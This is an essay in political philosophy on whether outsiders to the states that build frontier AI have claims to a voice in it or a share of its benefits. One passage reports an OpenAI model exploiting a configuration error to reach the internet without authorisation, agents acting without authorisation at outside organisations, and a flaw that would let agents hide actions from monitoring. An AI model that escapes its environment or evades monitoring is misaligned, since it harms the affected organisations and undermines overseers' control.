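# Who Has a Claim to a Say in Frontier AI and a Share of Its Benefits: Citizens of the States That Build It and Everyone Else

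## What standing means, and who decides about frontier AI now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies, chiefly in the United States and China, build these systems, and people in almost every country use them, work on them or live with their effects. Political philosophers have argued for decades about what the citizens of rich and powerful states owe to everyone else. Frontier AI extends that argument to the questions of who has a claim to a say over these systems and who has a claim to a share of their benefits. Governments at the United Nations have begun to press the same questions.

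A *host state* is a state where companies developing frontier AI are based. A *member* is a citizen or permanent resident of a host state, and an *outsider* is anyone else. A Bangladeshi accountant living in Dhaka is an outsider, but she becomes a member if she moves to Texas and gains permanent residence.

### Who decides

Company leaders make most of the decisions about frontier AI, the governments of host states make some, and investors have a limited role. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a research agenda by Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, describes AI development as the work of a handful of corporations in the United States, China and Europe, with consequences for the whole world. On September 29, 2026, executives of six American companies met President Donald Trump at the White House and signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence" with him. Five of the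 companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) develop advanced models, and the sixth, Nvidia, designs the processors on which much of the industry trains them. The number of signatories doesn't measure market share, and no Chinese developer signed, but it gives an idea of how few companies are involved. The supply of computing power also links the firms. Google and Amazon, both large sellers of computing capacity, own stakes in Anthropic, and Google builds rival models.

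The accord does not change who makes the main decisions. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), each company commits to monitor its models with internal controls, keep a team that checks those controls, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee ensure that problems get fixed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of the accord as "police yourselves". The text sets no penalties and does not settle who picks the auditors or what standards they apply.

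OpenAI had provided an example of this a few days earlier. In September one of its research models exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models, set teams of AI agents to try to escape from its research environments, and repaired the flaws they found. It resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By its account, OpenAI had also earlier suspended reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release.

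OpenAI decided both when to stop frontier AI training and when to resume it. Under the arrangements described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its Safety Advisory Group may review its safety decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Both bodies belong to the organisation whose decisions they examine. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The groups could inspect the systems and report what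 they found, but they had no power to stop or restart training.

Many people outside OpenAI had a stake in the pause, and their interests conflicted. The more than 100 organisations that the company has informed about unauthorised activity by its agents had reason to want a long pause, while customers waiting for a better product had reason to want a short one. Those customers were already waiting for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI delayed because, in the words of its head of safety systems, it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

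OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and the company's position is that society should decide where those limits lie. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments might play. "Society" could mean American voters, the members of all host states, or everyone alive, and each reading calls for very different institutions.

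The position of investors is clearest at Anthropic, which filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the classes of stock in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The public can buy Class A shares, which together can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries the other 50.1% on almost everything shareholders decide. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share. While all seven remain, any four can therefore settle nearly any question put to shareholders, although the seven own only about a tenth of the company's stock. If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

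Even the founders cannot vote on most seats on Anthropic's board, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with five seats, elects a majority of the directors. Its trustees are supposed to bring expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy, and no electorate chooses them. Amazon and Google have invested heavily but hold Class N shares, which carry votes only where the law requires them. Anthropic is an extreme case of a common practice, since 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

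Anthropic's reason for all this is to stop investors from pushing it off its mission. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges it to balance investors' interests against a wider good. According to the filing, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the interests it must balance include "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". Read literally, that phrase covers a great many people outside the company. Founders and trustees shielded from the stock market may treat those people better than ordinary shareholders would. But the people affected elect no one and cannot remove a director who weighs their interests badly.

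Host governments can also cut off people's access to frontier AI. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to them. The order covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

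Commerce first eased the restrictions two weeks later, in a second letter that lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The letter did not address Fable 5. Officials had imposed the requirement after a report that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use the models for cyberattacks. Anthropic called the matter a narrow misunderstanding. Outsiders could not judge who was right, because neither side had published the first letter when Hoefer discussed it in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026). Hoefer objected that a private letter to one company, unlike ordinary rulemaking, gives affected parties no chance to comment.

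### What it is to have standing

An American who disliked that letter could vote against the administration that sent it, but a Bangladeshi user who lost the same tool on the same day could not. Whether this difference is unfair depends on whether the Bangladeshi user had any claim on the American officials.

To have *standing* here is to have a claim that decision-makers must either meet or give good reasons for refusing. Having an interest is not enough. Someone may want a cheaper model, but a company does not wrong her by charging the old price. This sense of standing also differs from the legal one, the right to bring a case before a court. Philosophers also use the word for something more basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* (2015) attributes to contemporary cosmopolitans the view that all people have moral standing in their own right, and that each deserves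 the same consideration as anyone else. People who accept this view can still disagree about which particular claims follow from it.

Standing divides into three claims.

- A claim to a *share* is a claim to part of the benefits. The benefit may be money, but it may also be access to a model or to the computing power needed to run one. The claim may be to an equal part or only to some minimum.
- A claim to a *voice* is a claim to take part in the decision. Its strongest form is a vote, and weaker forms include a right to comment or to appeal.
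- A claim to *protection* is a claim that others not expose one to serious risk without justification, that they take precautions, and that they repair the harm if it comes.

Tallberg and colleagues sort the moral questions about AI governance into questions of procedure and questions of outcome. The claim to a voice is about procedure, and the other two claims are about outcomes.

A person can have any of these without the others. A holder of Anthropic's Class N shares is entitled to part of the company's value but has almost no vote. The trust that holds the Class T share elects most of Anthropic's board, but the share carries no economic rights. The organisations that OpenAI notified about its agents have only protection. They can insist that the agents stay out of their computers, but this doesn't entitle them to OpenAI's revenue or a seat on its board. Similarly, a permanent resident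 of the United States pays federal taxes and uses the services they fund, but cannot vote in federal elections.

These are legal entitlements, and a moral claim may exist where the law recognises none. But they show that an argument for one claim is not automatically an argument for the others. A farmer downwind of a chemical plant may deserve protection from a leak, but showing that she also deserves a share of the plant's profits requires a further argument.

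The claims affect one another in practice. Someone who has a share of the benefits but no say keeps that share only as long as those with a say allow it. Officials used their discretion to restore access for the firms on the June list, and users who were not on the list had no say in who was included.

### Scope, ground, site and content

Theories of justice disagree about several distinct things. The *scope* of a principle of justice is the set of people it applies to. The *ground* is the fact about those people, or about relations between them, that makes the principle apply. The *site* is what the principle governs, such as a tax code, a company's conduct or individuals' choices. The *content* is what the principle requires, such as equal shares, a decent minimum or freedom from harm.

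The claim that Americans owe each other fair chances in life because they all live under the same coercive laws has four parts. Its ground is the shared laws, its scope is everyone who lives under them, its content is fair chances, and its site is the institutions that distribute those chances, such as schools and taxes. A critic can reject any one of these and keep the others. For example, she might dispute only the scope, accepting that shared laws create demanding duties but pointing out that some American laws, such as export controls, also bind people abroad.

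The question here is what people owe one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this global justice and distinguishes it from international justice, where the parties are states. The difference matters for AI because a deal can satisfy a government and leave its citizens with nothing. According to the encyclopedia, a problem is one of global justice when, among other cases, an activity traceable to one state harms residents of another, or policies in one state could benefit people elsewhere. Frontier AI easily meets both conditions, but this does not yet establish that anyone has a claim to an equal share of the benefits or a vote.

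The deepest division is over what gives someone a claim. On an *associational* theory, people have demanding duties of distributive justice only to those with whom they share some institution or practice. *Statism*, the best-known version, identifies that association as the state, so an American owes fellow Americans things that she does not owe a Kenyan. *Cosmopolitanism* is the view that principles of distributive justice cover all persons.

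A view can be both associational and cosmopolitan, because the first label describes why people have claims of justice and the second describes who has them. Some cosmopolitans think that justice requires an association and that a global one now exists, made of trade, finance and common rules. Others think that being human is enough. The American philosopher John Rawls worked out principles of justice for a single society, and Charles Beitz, Darrel Moellendorf and Simon Caney have argued for applying principles of that kind to the whole world. Beitz, in his early work, and Moellendorf argued mainly from the ties that bind people across borders, while Caney argued from what all persons have in common.

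The two kinds of cosmopolitan can agree about the claims of everyone alive today and still disagree about a case like the June order. Suppose a host state permanently cuts foreigners off from its models, and using those models was a large part of what tied them to it. If their claims rest on those ties, the cut-off may weaken the same claims it violates, whereas claims that rest on humanity are unaffected. An associational cosmopolitan therefore needs to explain why a powerful state is not entitled to end its duties to foreigners by cutting its ties with them.

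### Three decisions and four people

The same cases recur throughout, so that the theories can be compared on equal terms. There are three decisions:

- **Decision A** is whether to train a more capable model. OpenAI's pause and restart are a real example, and at present the company decides.
- **Decision B** is whether to restrict foreign access to the model. The order of June 12 is a real example, and the host government decides.
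- **Decision C** is how to spend the tax revenue that the model yields. Legislators and officials of the host state decide.

Decision C concerns public money, not gifts. Anthropic has put about 5% of its stock into its own Public Benefit Fund. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, at which that stock would be worth about $75 billion. The co-founders have also each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. This money may do a great deal of good if it reaches outsiders. But it would reach them as a gift, and people have no grounds for complaint when a donor gives to someone else, as they would if they had a claim to a share.

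The four people are a voter in the United States, a worker in Nairobi who labels training data, an office clerk in Dhaka whose work depends on an American model, and a farmer in eastern Congo without internet access. They are illustrative examples that are not based on interviews and do not represent the average person in their countries.

| | A: train a more capable model | B: restrict foreign access | C: spend the tax revenue |
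|---|---|---|---|
| **Voter, United States** | Bears the risks and may gain or lose at work; can vote for people who would regulate | Keeps access if the order works as intended; can vote against those who issued it | Uses public services; votes for those who set the budget |
| **Data labeller, Nairobi** | May get more work from it or lose her work to it; bears the risks | Loses her contract if the job requires access to the model | Helped to make the product; gets nothing unless the host state spends abroad |
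| **Clerk, Dhaka** | May work faster or lose her job; bears the risks | Loses the tool she works with, perhaps overnight | Her employer's fees add to the taxable income; she has no vote on its use |
| **Farmer, eastern Congo** | Bears risks that need no internet connection, such as an engineered disease; may gain from new medicines | Loses little directly | Gains only if the host state spends abroad |

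Each person represents one kind of tie to frontier AI. The voter is a citizen of the state where the companies are based, the labeller has put work into the product, and the clerk has come to rely on it. Real people often have several of these ties at once. For example, a labeller in Nairobi may well use the model she helped to train. The set doesn't include a Chinese citizen, who would also belong to a host state but could not vote its government out, so belonging to a host state doesn't always bring influence over it. Even the American voter has much less influence over Decision A than over the other two decisions, because her government has left it largely to the companies.

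The farmer is the hardest case for most theories. She doesn't work for the developers or buy from them, and she can't vote for any official who has power over them. Under one principle of democracy, everyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to influence it, so the risks in the first column might be enough to entitle her to a say. If claims arise only from membership, work or use, she has no claim arising from frontier AI unless she is connected to it in some less visible way.

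## Fellow citizenship as the source of claims to equal shares

Statists hold that only people who share a government have claims against one another to equal shares. The Congolese farmer, the clerk in Dhaka and the data labeller in Nairobi all lack such a claim against Americans, because none of them lives under the government that taxes the AI companies. The labeller's work and the fees that the clerk's employer pays don't change this. Statists do allow outsiders claims to enough of something, such as food or security, but they hold that an outsider who has enough cannot complain that Americans have far more.

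### Rawls's two levels

Most of this debate starts from John Rawls, who set a much higher standard for a society than for relations between societies. Inside a society, his *difference principle* allows inequalities in income, wealth and similar goods only where they benefit the people who have least. Suppose everyone in a country would earn 30 under strict equality. A regulated market would pay the poorest 40 and the richest 90, while a freer market would pay the poorest 35 and the richest 200. The difference principle favours the regulated market because the poorest earn the most under it. The principle applies to what Rawls called the *basic structure*, the main institutions that together fix people's rights and life chances, and it still applies however rich the country becomes.

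In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls asked what terms representatives of different peoples would accept if they did not know how large or rich their own people was. A *people* in his sense is a political community with its own territory and government. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013), he thought they would agree to respect one another's independence, keep treaties, stay out of one another's affairs, go to war only in self-defence and honour human rights. They would also agree to help peoples whose circumstances prevent them from having a decent government. They would not ask for a difference principle between peoples, because a people with enough to run decent institutions needs no more.

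Rawls calls the promise to help the *duty of assistance*. Peoples owe it to *burdened societies*, which lack the political traditions, skills or resources to become *well-ordered*. A well-ordered society is roughly one that has decent institutions and respects human rights. The duty is to help a society reach that point, and it ends there even if the society is still poor. Rawls also doubted that money would be the main form of help, since a society with failing institutions may need advice and know-how more.

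Rawls defended the contrast partly by claiming that a people's wealth depends mainly on its own political culture and institutions, and that outsiders should respect its choices, such as how much to save. But he counted some undemocratic societies as well-ordered, so on his view a person can be poor because of policies she had no say in and still have no complaint against richer peoples. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh adds in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion* (2007) that Rawls ignored how far international factors shape the domestic ones he thought decisive.

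### The accident of birthplace

Rawls's own reasoning seems to count against stopping equality at the border. He held that nobody deserves to be born rich or talented, and that institutions should not turn such accidents into larger shares unless the worst-off gain. Being born in California instead of Congo is also undeserved. The philosopher Thomas Pogge, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called nationality "just one further deep contingency", like race or social class. He concluded that the global order, too, must be as good as possible for the people worst off under it.

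Statists reply that undeserved inequalities are not always unjust. One child may be born with better eyesight than another although nobody has treated either unfairly. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel held that arbitrary inequalities are unjust only when they come from institutions that people are forced to obey, as Miklosi (2016) explains in *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice*. If he was right, the arbitrariness of birthplace does not by itself make inequalities between people born in different countries unjust. But statists must then explain why sharing a state gives people claims to equality against one another and against nobody else. Michael Blake, Nagel and Andrea Sangiovanni give three different answers.

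### Force and its justification

Blake (2001), in *Distributive justice, state coercion, and autonomy*, argues that people have reason to care about relative shares only when they live under the same coercive state. His argument rests on the value of autonomy, which a person has when she is to some degree the author of her own life. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Coercion takes options away from people and subjects them to someone else's will, so a state must either justify its coercion to each person it coerces or stop.
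2. The state cannot stop, because nobody could plan a life without settled and enforced rules.
3. To justify those rules to the people who do worst under them, the state must show that they would do no better under any alternative.
4. Nothing except coercion of this kind creates a duty to care how one person's share compares with another's.
5. States do not coerce foreigners in this way.
6. A state therefore owes concern for relative shares to its own people and to nobody else.

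Even within one country, a government may not need to secure fair shares to justify its coercion. Most people think that a government may jail murderers even if its tax system is unfair. Reglitz (2011), in *Global Egalitarianism as a Practice-Independent Ideal*, argues, mainly against Nagel, that a government can be entitled to use force without achieving egalitarian justice. If that is right, coercion doesn't even explain why Americans owe one another fair shares.

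Blake can answer that different laws need different justifications. A law against murder protects everyone it binds, but the laws of property and tax help determine who ends up with what, and someone who ends up with the least can reasonably ask why legislators did not write those laws differently. He also argues separately that democracy has material preconditions. Simon Caney considers and rejects both arguments in *Coercion, Justification, and Inequality* (2015). Even if it succeeded, the argument from democracy would seem to support only a limit on the gap between rich and poor citizens, which is less than the difference principle demands.

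Another gap concerns the claim that only coercion can create a duty of equality. Abizadeh points out that the argument from autonomy shows at most that coercion is enough to create such a duty, which leaves open whether it could have other sources. Blake replied, in correspondence that Abizadeh reports, that no other plausible source has been found.

*Is Coercion a Ground of Distributive Justice?* (Sangiovanni 2016) defends an example that Sangiovanni had designed to show that citizens can owe each other fair shares without coercion. A terrorist attack on a just country disables its police, its army and any possible replacements for several years. Crime rises, but most citizens still obey the law out of solidarity, and each knows that the others will too. The legislature still passes laws and the government still provides services. A group of rich citizens now argues that they no longer owe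 the steep taxes that keep shares fair, because nobody can force them to pay. Sangiovanni thinks they are wrong. If he is right, coercion was not what made them owe the taxes.

Blake replied that such a country is very unlikely to exist. This reply is weak because his own book relies on 16 invented cases about the imaginary states of Borduria and Sylvania. His better reply grants that the rich still owe the taxes but argues that the story contains a hidden threat, because citizens who break the law could lose its protection. Sangiovanni therefore changes the story so that everyone knows a person who stops paying will keep all her rights, and the rich still seem to owe the taxes.

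Blake might add that the rich made their fortunes under laws that police once enforced, and that a few years without police do not cancel what they owe. But the legislature in the example keeps passing new laws, and it is hard to believe that citizens would owe one another less under these than under the old ones. The example seems to refute the claim that equality depends on force.

Blake's definition of coercion creates another problem for him. In his later work, he holds that a proposal coerces someone only if it would leave her worse off than she morally ought to be. By this definition, most hard bargaining between rich and poor states is not coercion. But Sangiovanni notes that a fair law against murder leaves a murderer no worse off than he ought to be. The law therefore does not coerce him under Blake's definition, even though criminal law was Blake's main example of state coercion.

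States also use force on foreigners, most obviously at borders. Blake answers that each form of coercion needs its own form of justification, and that only a legal system that governs people's property, contracts and work has to justify their relative shares to them. A Canadian may trade with Americans every day, but Canadian law regulates her dealings. On one reading, Blake's answer means that a state owes this justification only to people it coerces through law. Abizadeh calls that reading perverse, because a state could then coerce foreigners by decree, without legal safeguards, and cite the missing safeguards as its reason for owing them nothing.

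### Acting in the citizens' name

Nagel's *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) adds a condition that force at a border does not meet. Citizens, he wrote, have a "dual role": they are subject to the law, and they are also the people in whose name the state exercises its authority. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018), a set of course notes, traces his presumption against arbitrary inequalities to this role. Nagel left some steps of the argument unstated, and Miklosi supplies them:

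1. An undeserved inequality is unjust only if some agent is responsible for it.
2. A state forces its citizens to follow its rules, claims to act in their name, and expects them to accept and uphold the rules.
3. This makes the citizens jointly responsible for the results, including the inequalities that the rules produce or permit.
4. People whom the state makes responsible in this way can ask why they should accept the results, and only an egalitarian distribution answers them.
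5. No institution stands in this relation to people in different states.
6. Claims of socioeconomic justice therefore hold only among fellow citizens.

Thousands of engineers, customers and investors can each act blamelessly and together make the founders of an AI company enormously rich. No individual among them is responsible for the resulting inequality, but a state can be, because it has a central procedure for making decisions and the power to carry them out, and it could have taxed the founders more.

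Miklosi denies that every injustice needs a responsible agent. He also argues that, even if one is needed, Nagel's own link between authority and justice leads to standards of justice for the state system as a whole rather than for each state separately. This second argument has some merit, since a state's authority over its territory depends partly on recognition by other states.

The philosopher A. J. Julius attacked the requirement that a state act in its subjects' name. His paper "Nagel's Atlas" starts from Nagel's assumptions and still concludes that justice is global, according to a blog post of the same title by Harry (2005). On Nagel's account, a president who claims to govern on behalf of her people must justify unequal shares to them, but a warlord who rules by terror and never asks anyone to accept his rule need not, so he owes people less because he treats them worse. Abizadeh,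 who credits Julius with the point, adds that on this account, the closer a tyrant's rule comes to slavery, the less anyone could criticise it as unjust.

Nagel had anticipated part of this. He argued that colonial governments did in a sense rule in their subjects' name, because they expected their subjects to uphold colonial law and intended that law to serve them. The claim about intentions is historically doubtful. Abizadeh replies that it would not help Nagel even if it were true. If every ruler counts as ruling in its subjects' name, he argues, then this condition adds nothing to plain coercion, and if some rulers do not, they escape the demands of justice.

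A follower of Nagel can still say that the warlord violates humanitarian duties, which forbid anyone to commit murder or assault, and that he should give up power rather than keep it and distribute shares more fairly. Both points are correct, but his subjects may also object that he keeps the country's oil revenue, and Nagel's theory doesn't let them call this unjust.

### Supplying the means to plan a life

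Sangiovanni thinks that claims to equality come from what people in a state do for one another. Heaney (2016) sets out the argument in *Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism*:

1. What people owe one another in matters of distribution depends on the relations that actually hold between them.
2. People who together supply the goods that each of them needs to form and follow a plan of life owe one another a fair return, and the fair return is equality.
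3. People in the same state supply these goods to one another by obeying its laws, paying its taxes and keeping its institutions going.
4. The global order does not supply them, and relies on states to do so.
5. Equality is therefore a duty among people in the same state, and the duties beyond it are weaker.

An engineer in Seattle can build a career because millions of people honour contracts, leave her property alone and help to pay for courts and police. Many of them have gained much less from these arrangements than she has. Sangiovanni holds that the rich depend on the compliance of the poor even in a minimal state that provides only courts, police and an army, so they do not give the poor a fair return merely by keeping that state going.

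It is less clear why the return should be equal when contributions differ. Sangiovanni answers that nobody's talent or wealth would be worth much outside the order that everyone maintains, so small differences in contribution do not earn people different shares. The dependence he describes is real, but it supports a substantial return more clearly than an equal one. His account also has to cover people who contribute very little. He includes disabled citizens because they obey the law and pay taxes, but some people are too ill to do either.

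Heaney accepts Sangiovanni's moral premises but argues that reciprocity extends across borders, because foreign investment and trade also tie people's plans of life together. In earlier work that Heaney quotes, Sangiovanni argued that reciprocity stops at the border because the global order lacks the money, laws and officials to sustain any society on its own.

### What triggers justice and what justice needs

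Some statists argue more directly. Distributive justice requires a basic structure, with its laws, courts and taxes; the world as a whole has none; so distributive justice does not apply to the world as a whole. Abizadeh objects that "requires" can mean different things here. An *existence condition* triggers a claim, and where it is missing nobody has the claim. An *instrumental condition* is a means of satisfying a claim that people already have. A fair trial requires a court, but a prisoner in a town without one still has a claim to a fair trial, and the town ought to set up a court. (Abizadeh also recognises *constitutive conditions*, which are parts of the thing required, as an impartial judge is part of a fair trial.)

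Rawls cared about the basic structure partly because he thought that many separate bargains, each of them fair, could gradually undermine the conditions that make fair bargaining possible, and that only large institutions could prevent this. If he was right, people who already deal with one another across borders have a claim that someone build such institutions, or the next best thing where a just global structure is impossible. Nagel thought that states have no duty to build them. He thought the likeliest path to global justice runs through "patently unjust and illegitimate global structures of power" that people could later take over and reform (quoted in Lowry, 2008, *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism*).

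Abizadeh's distinction weakens Blake's and Nagel's views less. They hold that coercion triggers claims to equality, so they can reply that without coercion there is nothing to justify. Against Sangiovanni, Abizadeh argues that justice may require supplying collective goods, in which case supplying them cannot also be a condition for having claims of justice. Sangiovanni can answer that nobody owes a return for something she has not received. This is right about reciprocity, but it leaves open whether reciprocity is the only source of claims to equality.

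### Tax revenue, access and training

The theories differ most from cosmopolitanism over Decision C, how to spend the tax revenue from frontier AI. The American voter has a claim to fair shares on all three arguments. American law defines the companies' property and binds her whether she likes it or not. Her government makes that law in her name. And the companies could not operate unless she and others obeyed the law and paid for the courts. If the difference principle determines fair shares, the tax and spending system as a whole must do as much as possible for the worst-off Americans, which need not include a payment to the voter, since she may be rich.

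Other members of host states have similar claims. A permanent resident of Texas cannot vote in federal elections, so it is slightly awkward for Nagel to say that Congress acts in her name. But she obeys the law and pays taxes, which is enough to give her a claim on Blake's and Sangiovanni's accounts. A Chinese citizen likewise has a claim to a fair share of Chinese revenue, although she cannot vote her government out.

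The clerk's employer pays for a service, and the labeller earns a wage. Neither woman lives under American law or helps to maintain it, so their claims to equal shares are against their own states. If Kenya taxes what foreign AI companies earn there, the labeller has the same kind of claim to that revenue as the voter has to American revenue. The farmer has such a claim against the Congolese government, though a fair share of a very small budget will not do much for her. All three can claim only a minimum from the United States, and different authors define that minimum differently.

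- Rawls's minimum has two parts. Human rights guarantee every person some material security and physical safety, and burdened societies receive help until they are well-ordered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a limit on inequality itself, which becomes unjust if, for example, it prevents peoples from negotiating treaties as equals.
- Blake's minimum is whatever a person needs for minimal autonomous functioning. Autonomy in his sense involves the mental capacity to judge and choose, an adequate range of options, and independence from domination by others. States should therefore support weak states that cannot secure this minimum, encourage democracy where it is missing and avoid undermining it where it exists, as Sangiovanni summarises the view.
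- Nagel's minimum is the lowest. It covers basic needs, with duties to prevent starvation, assault and murder. Lowry notes that it is a fixed threshold and involves no comparison with what others have.
- Sangiovanni's argument sets no fixed floor. It gives outsiders a fair return on any collective goods that they help to supply through international institutions, so members of a body like the European Union owe one another more than strangers do. Any duty to rescue people who have contributed nothing must rest on something other than reciprocity.

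Nagel also regards his minimum as a matter of humanity, not justice. As Reglitz explains, claims of justice are enforceable entitlements. A government that ignores them weakens its own right to rule, whereas one that neglects a humanitarian duty has merely behaved less well than it should.

A fixed minimum becomes a smaller share of revenue as revenue grows. Suppose that the American part of the minimum costs $20 billion a year, and that tax revenue from AI rises from $100 billion to $500 billion (these figures are invented). The voter can ask the government to justify how it spends all $500 billion. The outsiders' claim stays at $20 billion, which falls from a fifth of the revenue to a twenty-fifth. The clerk in Dhaka, who has an office job, may already be above the minimum, in which case she has no claim to any of the $20 billion.

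Decision B is whether to restrict foreign access. Under Blake's later definition, an order like the one of June 12 coerces the clerk only if it leaves her worse off than she ought to be, so she must already have had a claim to the model or fall below the minimum without it. Nagel said that immigration laws are merely enforced against foreigners, who need not accept them and so have no claim to a justification. His reasoning also applies to the clerk. Rawls would hold the United States to any treaty that promised access. He might also object if the cut-off disabled the tax office or hospitals of a burdened society, since that would undermine the aim of the duty of assistance. The American voter, who also lost access to the models in June, can demand a justification from her government without showing that any of these conditions is met.

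A company makes Decision A, whether to train a more capable model. Rawls applied the difference principle to the laws under which companies operate, not directly to their decisions. The voter can therefore ask her government to justify its rules on AI development to the Americans who lose their jobs as a result. If the clerk loses her job, she must look to Bangladesh for support, and the host state has a duty to her only if she falls below the minimum.

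Rawls counts the farmer's physical safety as part of that minimum, and Nagel's duty to prevent killing covers her too. A disease engineered with a model's help could take that safety away. But a list of things everyone must have doesn't set a limit on the risk of losing them that a company may impose on her.

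## Economic ties and power that cross borders as a source of claims

Many opponents of statism agree with statists that claims to fair shares come from shared institutions, but disagree with them about which institutions people share. The clerk in Dhaka has no part in American government, but her employer does business under trade and finance rules that also bind companies in Seattle, and American officials can take away a tool she uses. If either fact is enough to create demands of justice, Americans may owe her more than a fixed minimum.

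### Whether trade is enough

Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge tried to show that Rawls's own reasoning extends his principles to the whole world. Their argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, runs roughly as follows:

1. Rawls's principles apply to a society's basic structure because it sets the terms on which people cooperate and divides the gains among them.
2. The institutions of world trade do the same across borders.
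3. There is therefore a global basic structure, and cooperation does not stop at national borders.
4. People choosing fair principles for this structure should not know which country they belong to.
5. They would therefore choose the difference principle for everyone.

On this view, global institutions, including the rules on which country may tax a company's profits, must do as much as possible for the worst-off people in the world. The farmer in eastern Congo may well be one of them. So Congress cannot fully defend its use of AI revenue (Decision C) by showing that the worst-off Americans do as well as possible.

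The political philosopher Brian Barry argued that when people trade freely, both sides presumably gain, and neither acquires a duty of fair play towards the other. He denied that trade is the kind of cooperation that creates such duties. Nobody thinks that the Beaker Folk of prehistoric Europe formed a single cooperative enterprise with their trading partners.

According to notes from Pomona College, Barry also considered what other kinds of justice might require across borders. Justice as fidelity means keeping promises, but rich countries have presumably not promised large transfers to poor ones. Justice as requital means paying a fair price, so companies violate it when they evade poor countries' taxes by lying about the prices of their imports and exports. Justice as fair play means doing one's part in a common practice, but there is no worldwide practice of relieving poverty in which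 a rich country could fail to do its part. The clerk's employer can therefore insist that an AI company deliver what it sold at an honest price, but neither the employer nor the clerk can claim part of the company's profits.

Barry was right that the amount of trade does not matter by itself. If an AI company sold ten times as many subscriptions in Bangladesh, its relationship to its customers there would be the same. His prehistoric example is weaker against the claim about rules, because the Beaker Folk had no common patent law and no organisation that could shut a village out of every market for breaking one. Barry also limited his claim to trade that people enter freely, which leaves open what traders owe to people who have no reasonable alternative to trading.

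### Rules that states cannot refuse

Cohen and Sabel (2006), in *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?*, reject Nagel's view that global justice is impossible without a global state. One of their examples is the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members cannot pick which of its rules to follow. A government that left would lose access to world markets and impoverish its people. Cohen and Sabel therefore call it "almost facetious" to say that Bangladeshis who dislike the rules should blame their own government for accepting them, since everyone knows that the government had no real choice. They conclude that the WTO in effect makes rules for citizens directly.

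In their account, then, the duty arises from trade together with a rule-making body that states cannot realistically leave. This duty, which they call *inclusion*, demands less than equality. It means roughly that those who make the rules must give some weight to the interests of everyone who lives under them. Darrel Moellendorf reaches a similar position. He argues that duties of justice arise in an association that is fairly strong, largely involuntary, under human control and the source of many of the background rules of public life. He thinks that both states and the world economy meet these conditions, but that fellow citizens owe one another equal citizenship, while participants in the world economy owe one another only reciprocity.

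The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that such examples support any principle about shares. If the WTO forces a harmful policy on a weak country, the obvious remedy is for the WTO to stop, and people can condemn the policy without believing in global equality. This is a good objection to inferring equal shares directly from the WTO's power. It is a weaker objection to inclusion, because demanding that the WTO stop harming weak countries already involves demanding that it take their people's interests into account.

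### Coercion without a global state

The June order came from one government acting alone, so the clerk needs an account of power that doesn't depend on an organisation like the WTO. Valentini offers one in *Coercion and (Global) Justice*. She agrees with Blake and Nagel that principles of justice exist to justify coercion, but she thinks they define coercion too narrowly. She distinguishes two kinds.

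- In *interactional coercion*, a person or organisation foreseeably and avoidably places a non-trivial constraint on someone's freedom, compared with the freedom she would have had without the intervention.
- In *systemic coercion*, a system of formal or informal rules places such a constraint on someone, compared with the freedom she would have had without that system.

The systemic kind covers cases in which nobody in particular has done wrong. In Valentini's example, a chief executive can save a firm only by dismissing much of its workforce. The workers have no unemployment insurance, so they must take any job, however bad the terms. The executive has not acted unjustly, but the workers can still object to a system that leaves them dependent on whatever the market offers. Everyone who supports the system by following its rules shares responsibility for it. Similarly, people in a slave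 society who own no slaves share responsibility for slavery, although they are not to blame if they do what they reasonably can to end it.

Valentini finds both kinds of coercion in the world and concludes that principles of socioeconomic justice apply globally. In a review essay, Tan reads her as defending duties that require more than humanitarian aid but not necessarily global equality.

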